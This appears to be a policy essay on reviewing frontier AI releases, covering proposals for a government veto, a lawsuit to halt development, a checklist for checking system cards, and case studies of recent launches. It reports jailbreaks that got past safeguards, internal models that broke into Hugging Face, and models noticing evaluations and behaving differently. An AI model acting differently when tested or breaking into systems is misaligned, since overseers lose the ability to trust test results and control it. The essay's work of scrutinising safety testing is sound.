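Sexton wants the government to have the power to block a model's release. Under the memo's proposal, a model that failed review could not be sold, much as an unapproved medicine can't. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors could run the reviews. Decisions to block a model would have time limits, and officials would explain them as openly as they could.

| Proposal | Who decides on release | If the tester is slow | Main weakness |
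|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Developer | Developer can launch | Developers can refuse or leave |
| Mandatory testing without a veto | Developer | Developer can launch after the deadline | A bad result doesn't stop a launch |
| Approval by CAISI | Government | The model waits | Delay and political pressure |
| Approval through private auditors | Auditors, or the government on their advice | The model waits | Developers pay the auditors |

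Governments have an advantage in expertise on secret weapons research and attacks on their own networks, but they know much less than developers about how a model was trained or why it misbehaves. Private auditors could hire specialists at higher salaries, but Sexton points out that they would find it harder to use classified information. They might also approve models without proper scrutiny, because the developers they audit would pay them.

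Speed is a serious problem for approval. The Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July, two sets of GPT-6 models in September and GPT-6.2 in November. If approval had taken six months, GPT-5.6 would have arrived in January 2027, after OpenAI had built three newer sets of models. Security teams would have spent those months defending themselves with older tools. CAISI's work on GPT-5.6 took a few weeks at most after the preview began, which suggests that a fast review is possible. However, outsiders cannot tell how thorough that work was.

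Favouritism is a problem for the current system as well as a new one. According to Sexton, the order against Fable 5 was issued without a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a jailbreak and told officials who hadn't taken part in the earlier safety tests. Sexton asks whether the administration would have done the same to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or whether it was punishing Anthropic after the company's relationship with the Department of War broke down.

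The comparison with GPT-5.5 is weak because Sexton supports it with an article about which model is better at coding, not which is better at breaking into networks. Two weeks after the order, the administration also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but it asked OpenAI and ordered Anthropic. It never explained why it lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, so nobody can check whether it treated both companies fairly.

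A law with published standards would make favouritism easier to detect. It would also give the same officials more power, and Sexton accepts that a future administration could block releases for reasons unrelated to safety. Private auditors would reduce politicians' influence over the decision, but perhaps not enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before launch whether a model should be released, and that it leaves the final power with a political appointee.

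National security is the best argument for giving governments some power to stop a release. If officials learn from secret intelligence that a model could break into the banking system, they shouldn't need a chief executive's agreement to stop its release. But governments have other security interests. They may want to keep a useful hacking tool for their own agencies or, as in September, to see a model before an ally does. A broad approval power would let them pursue those aims in the name of safety.

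Under mandatory approval, a developer must show that its model is safe, but researchers haven't yet agreed on what evidence would show that. If the model can instead launch unless the government identifies a specific danger, officials need only show, for example, that they got past the safeguards in three hours and used the model to attack a power grid simulator. That is much easier to show, but this approach misses dangers that nobody thought to test for.

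For now, mandatory testing with a limited power to delay release seems better than requiring full approval. An agency that found a specific danger could hold a model for 20 working days while the developer fixed it. A longer delay would require a judge's approval, in a closed hearing if the evidence was secret. This would prevent a developer from launching just because the agency was slow to write up a serious finding, while also preventing officials from blocking a company indefinitely without giving reasons to someone outside the administration. The rule would have been hard to apply to UK AISI's results on GPT-5.6. Universal jailbreaks found within hours seem like grounds for a delay, but every version might have had some, so the law would need to specify how much effort an attack must take before the safeguards are good enough.

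Rules about release would still not cover models that a developer keeps for its own staff. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released to the public. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could cover such a case if an auditor noticed the danger in time.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

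A court order against development would cover the internal models that a release review misses, and it wouldn't depend on the White House. But a judge would have to decide which models are too advanced and what evidence would justify resuming work, with far less technical help than CAISI has. The order would also bind only the companies in the case, so developers elsewhere could continue.

The evidence in the suit includes doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their own models. They publish these doubts partly because nobody forces them to stay silent. If a court treated those admissions as proof of an unfair business practice, other companies' lawyers would advise them to publish less, and outsiders would lose some of the best information they have about unreleased models. A law requiring developers to disclose the same facts would reduce that risk, because staying silent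 would also be illegal.

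## Checking from public documents whether a launch was properly reviewed

Outsiders can check part of a safety review using the system card, the safety framework, any Risk Report and anything outside evaluators publish. These documents can often show whether testers had the right version of the model and whether they finished in time. They are much weaker evidence of how good the tests were.

| Question | Where to look first | Warning sign |
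|---|---|---|
| Was the tested checkpoint the one released? | System card's introduction; evaluator's own report | An early snapshot, with no comparison to the final model |
| Did the tests finish before staff, partners and the public got the model? | Evaluator's dates; the card's section on internal use; customer quotes in the launch post | The only date is the launch date |
| Which results came from outsiders, and in whose words? | Evaluator's own website | The developer's paraphrase, with nothing from the evaluator |
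| Which threshold did the developer judge crossed, and who decided? | System card, read beside the safety framework | "We" throughout, with no named role |
| What would have blocked the launch? | Safety framework; any section on the release decision | Scores without a pass mark |
| What did the developer redact? | Risk Report; evaluator's note on redactions | Missing passages, with no reason or category given |

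It helps to put all the dates in order before reading any results, since a good test of the wrong version may not matter much. The next step is to compare the card's contents list with those of the developer's previous cards. Developers reuse the same structure, so a missing section stands out. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview had a section called "Release decision process" on page 13, but the contents list of its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section with that name.

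It also helps to save a copy of the card on launch day, because developers edit cards afterwards. In June, Anthropic's card for Fable 5 first rated the risk from misalignment "low", and Anthropic later corrected this to "very low". In September it rated the same risk "low" for Mythos 5.1. Someone who compared the September card with the original June version, rather than the corrected one, would miss that Anthropic had become more worried.

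### Checking Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The launch is a good one to check because METR published its own account the same day. Page numbers in the table refer to the system card unless marked otherwise.

| Question | What the documents show | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Final snapshots, unless a section specifies another (p. 12) | Outsiders had "different iterations" (p. 13), so each of their results needs a separate check |
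| Timing | Card published on launch day; METR had access for 10 business days; a section covers pilot use (p. 94) | The summary and introduction don't say when staff or customers first got the model |
| Outside results | Anthropic ran most tests itself (p. 13); METR's work is on p. 40 and extra cybersecurity testing on p. 57 | How much of the outside evidence was independent |
| Thresholds | CB-1 crossed, CB-2 not crossed, and risk from automated research low (p. 2) | The summary names no person or committee |
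| Blocking result | Outside evaluators' input contributes to launch decisions (p. 13) | What result would have stopped the launch |
| Redactions | The card updates August's redacted Risk Report, which explains the scope of redactions on its own p. 15 | The withheld evidence |

The row on outside results looks better in the card's summary than in METR's account. Anthropic wrote that METR's external testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment" of automated research. But METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic and on background knowledge of earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR added only a small number of its own tests.

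METR's work was still useful, since an experienced outsider may notice a contradiction in a company's figures. But if Anthropic had measured something badly, METR could easily have repeated the mistake. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate sets of tests would be.

METR also disclosed that it drafted the summary, that Anthropic could review and edit it, and that METR signed off on the final text. A summary produced this way is better than a developer's paraphrase, though readers can't see what Anthropic changed.

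A checker should also look for evaluators who tested an earlier model but not the new one. UK AISI had tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic reportedly left it out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time that had happened with one of the company's models. The exclusion may have been temporary, because November's card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on UK AISI's testing.

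It is harder to check whether a model reached a risk threshold. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold on harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive (p. 3) because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both are fair criticisms of the test, but Anthropic launched the model without resolving whether it had reached the threshold, and didn't explain in the summary what a conclusive score would have required.

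Overall, the documents support the claim that Anthropic tested the model it released and published the main results on time, but an outsider can tell little from them about what would have stopped the launch.

### Dates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

The dates an evaluator publishes can fill gaps in the developer's account. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, gives an unusually complete set of dates in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

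| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 October | It gave OpenAI preliminary findings |
| 6 November | It received updated versions configured as candidates for launch |
| 13 November | It delivered its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI released the model and its system card |
| 2 December | SecureBio published a summary |

SecureBio had the model for 15 working days, but had the launch candidates for only about five of them. The final report arrived on a Friday and OpenAI launched the model the following Tuesday, so OpenAI had one working day to act on anything new.

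The preliminary findings mattered more. SecureBio had tested a version with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse requests for help with evading screening. An early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Versions with all production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have got dangerous answers. But they would have depended on one layer of protection instead of the two in OpenAI's earlier models.

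This is good evidence, rare in public documents, that an outside evaluator prompted a change to a model before launch. OpenAI made the change because SecureBio reported a problem after five days, 18 days before release. A checker who finds only the date of a final report should ask whether the evaluator sent anything earlier.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had the same first two ratings but was below High in self-improvement. Going by the numbering in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card covers the threshold judgements in section 2 and internal deployment in section 1.2. OpenAI's framework requires stronger security for models rated High in self-improvement, so anyone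 checking that rating should look for it.

The first question on the checklist is harder to answer for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November. METR's findings in the card (METR, 2026) date from 23 September, 47 days earlier, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR thought it unlikely that this snapshot could fully automate AI research. A later version could be more capable, so the finding is weaker evidence about the released model.

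METR handled this well by giving the date at the top and pointing readers to its newer assessment of Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information. Without that note, a reader would reasonably assume that a section in November's card described November's model. UK AISI had a similar problem with Mythos Preview, whose final version was substantially more capable than the early one it had first tested.

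### Launches with late or missing documents

Sometimes the main document, the model card, isn't available at launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers and developers on 25 March 2025, and to free users within days. It published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the initial release. Google had told the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models.

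Google told TechCrunch that the March version was an "experimental" release, that the company had already done safety testing and adversarial red teaming, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google may well have finished the tests, but the public was using the model, and calling it experimental didn't lower the risk to them or let anybody check Google's account. The card Google eventually published was six pages long, and outside experts complained that it left out important safety details.

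OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it wouldn't get a separate system card. A month later, OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT and published some safety results on a new website dedicated to such results.

That explanation is stronger than Google's. If a model is no more capable than one the developer has already reviewed, a full set of dangerous capability tests may add little. But a reader needs some results to confirm that the new model is less capable. OpenAI could have published a two-page comparison with its strongest earlier model on launch day.

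California now requires developers to publish a transparency report for any new model above the state's compute threshold, even if they call the release "experimental" or say the model isn't a frontier one, so neither explanation would work as well today. Smaller models can still fall outside the rule.

OpenAI's practice has also improved. On 22 September 2026, the day it launched the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI added an appendix about them to Astra's system card. A week later it added another about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An appendix is easier to miss than a separate card, so it helps to check the larger model's card before concluding that a smaller model has no published results.

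### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Few people will check every launch themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A+ to F, and the institute averaged their grades.

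Risk assessment is the area closest to a launch review. Its six indicators cover tests of dangerous capabilities, how hard testers tried to elicit those capabilities, trials measuring how much a model helps people, independent review of the tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding flaws. The institute grades what companies have done for their current flagship models and ignores what they have only promised.

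| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

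The institute ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment by a narrow margin, and all three leaders get a C+. It credits OpenAI with running a broader set of tests and using a more varied group of outside testers. It credits Anthropic for its tests of automated research and of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer.

Several of the reviewers' criticisms match items on the checklist. The reviewers found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. They found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision. They also wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before giving staff broad access, which OpenAI has since done for Astra.

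The numerical scores are more useful than the letter grades. OpenAI has fallen from C+ to C since the previous index, but it missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by only 0.02 points. That difference is too small to support any conclusion about the company. The 0.67-point gap between Meta and xAI is much more likely to be meaningful.

All five companies that answered the survey scored higher than the four that didn't. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also helps a company's score directly, because taking part is itself an indicator and the answers can fill gaps that reviewers would otherwise treat as missing evidence. The grades could therefore underrate a company that tests carefully but publishes little, and overrate one with a good communications team.

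The seven reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or an average of As and Ds. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, six days before Fable 5 came out and three months before Astra. The index is useful for seeing which companies disclose enough to check, but it shouldn't replace checking any launch after 3 June.

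*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, takes a narrower approach. It compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. It judges how transparent and verifiable the documents are but doesn't grade the models or the companies, so it doesn't treat good documentation as proof that a model is safe.

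### Whether the tests were any good

A test that uses the right checkpoint and finishes on time can still measure the wrong thing if the model notices the test and acts differently. The card for Mythos 5.2 includes an automated audit of the model's behaviour, in which another AI system with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for signs that the model had noticed it was being tested. In 43% of transcripts, these signs were linked to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

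Anthropic deserves credit for measuring evaluation awareness. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, noticing the test changed the model's behaviour.

The missing estimate could matter a lot. Suppose an audit found misconduct in 1% of transcripts, and the model always behaved well in the 43% where it had noticed the test. All the misconduct would then be in the other 57%, at a rate of about 1.8% (1% ÷ 0.57). If the model never thought it was being tested in real use, 1.8% would be the better prediction. The audit could also overstate misconduct, because OpenAI's models have behaved worse in some tests than in comparable real work. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by publishing separate misconduct rates for transcripts above and below its cut-off, though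 the two groups might also differ in difficulty.

Developers sometimes reveal a test's limits only after launch. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training and how its trap based on the Hugging Face break-in related to that training. This matters because a model may pass a test by having practised on something similar rather than by having learned something general. On 22 September OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, which it had run with the wrong settings. Publishing corrections is good practice, and outsiders would have had little chance of finding this error.

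A threshold without a number is hard to check, even when the results are detailed. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of specialists use the model to write reports on difficult biology and chemistry tasks. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what higher number would have changed the answer. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether the next model would cross the threshold at 20 days or at 100.

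Anthropic's threshold for automated research is numerical, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but whether the model had reached it was still disputed. Days before the launch, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was wrong to judge the model below the threshold. The question is difficult partly because METR's estimate covered a whole company's research, while Anthropic has to judge a single model in the card.

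### Whether anyone could have said no

Developers publish system cards almost only for models they have decided to release, so a company that approves every model could produce much the same documents as one that rejects half. The card for Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic withheld from the public, is a partial exception. But neither that decision nor the pauses of August and November show whether a reviewer could have stopped an ordinary launch against the chief executive's wishes.

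SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a finding can lead to a fix, but a fix that takes a few days is much easier to accept than a refusal. A checker can learn more from cases where the evaluators objected and the developer had no quick fix. Public documents contain few such cases, perhaps because they are rare or because developers settle them privately.

A developer could make its process easier to check by writing down, before testing starts, which results would block the launch. If it didn't want to reveal those limits in advance, it could publish a hash of them, as Anthropic does for unfixed software flaws, and release the text after the decision. The developer could still choose limits its model was certain to meet, so an outside evaluator should comment on them before the tests begin.
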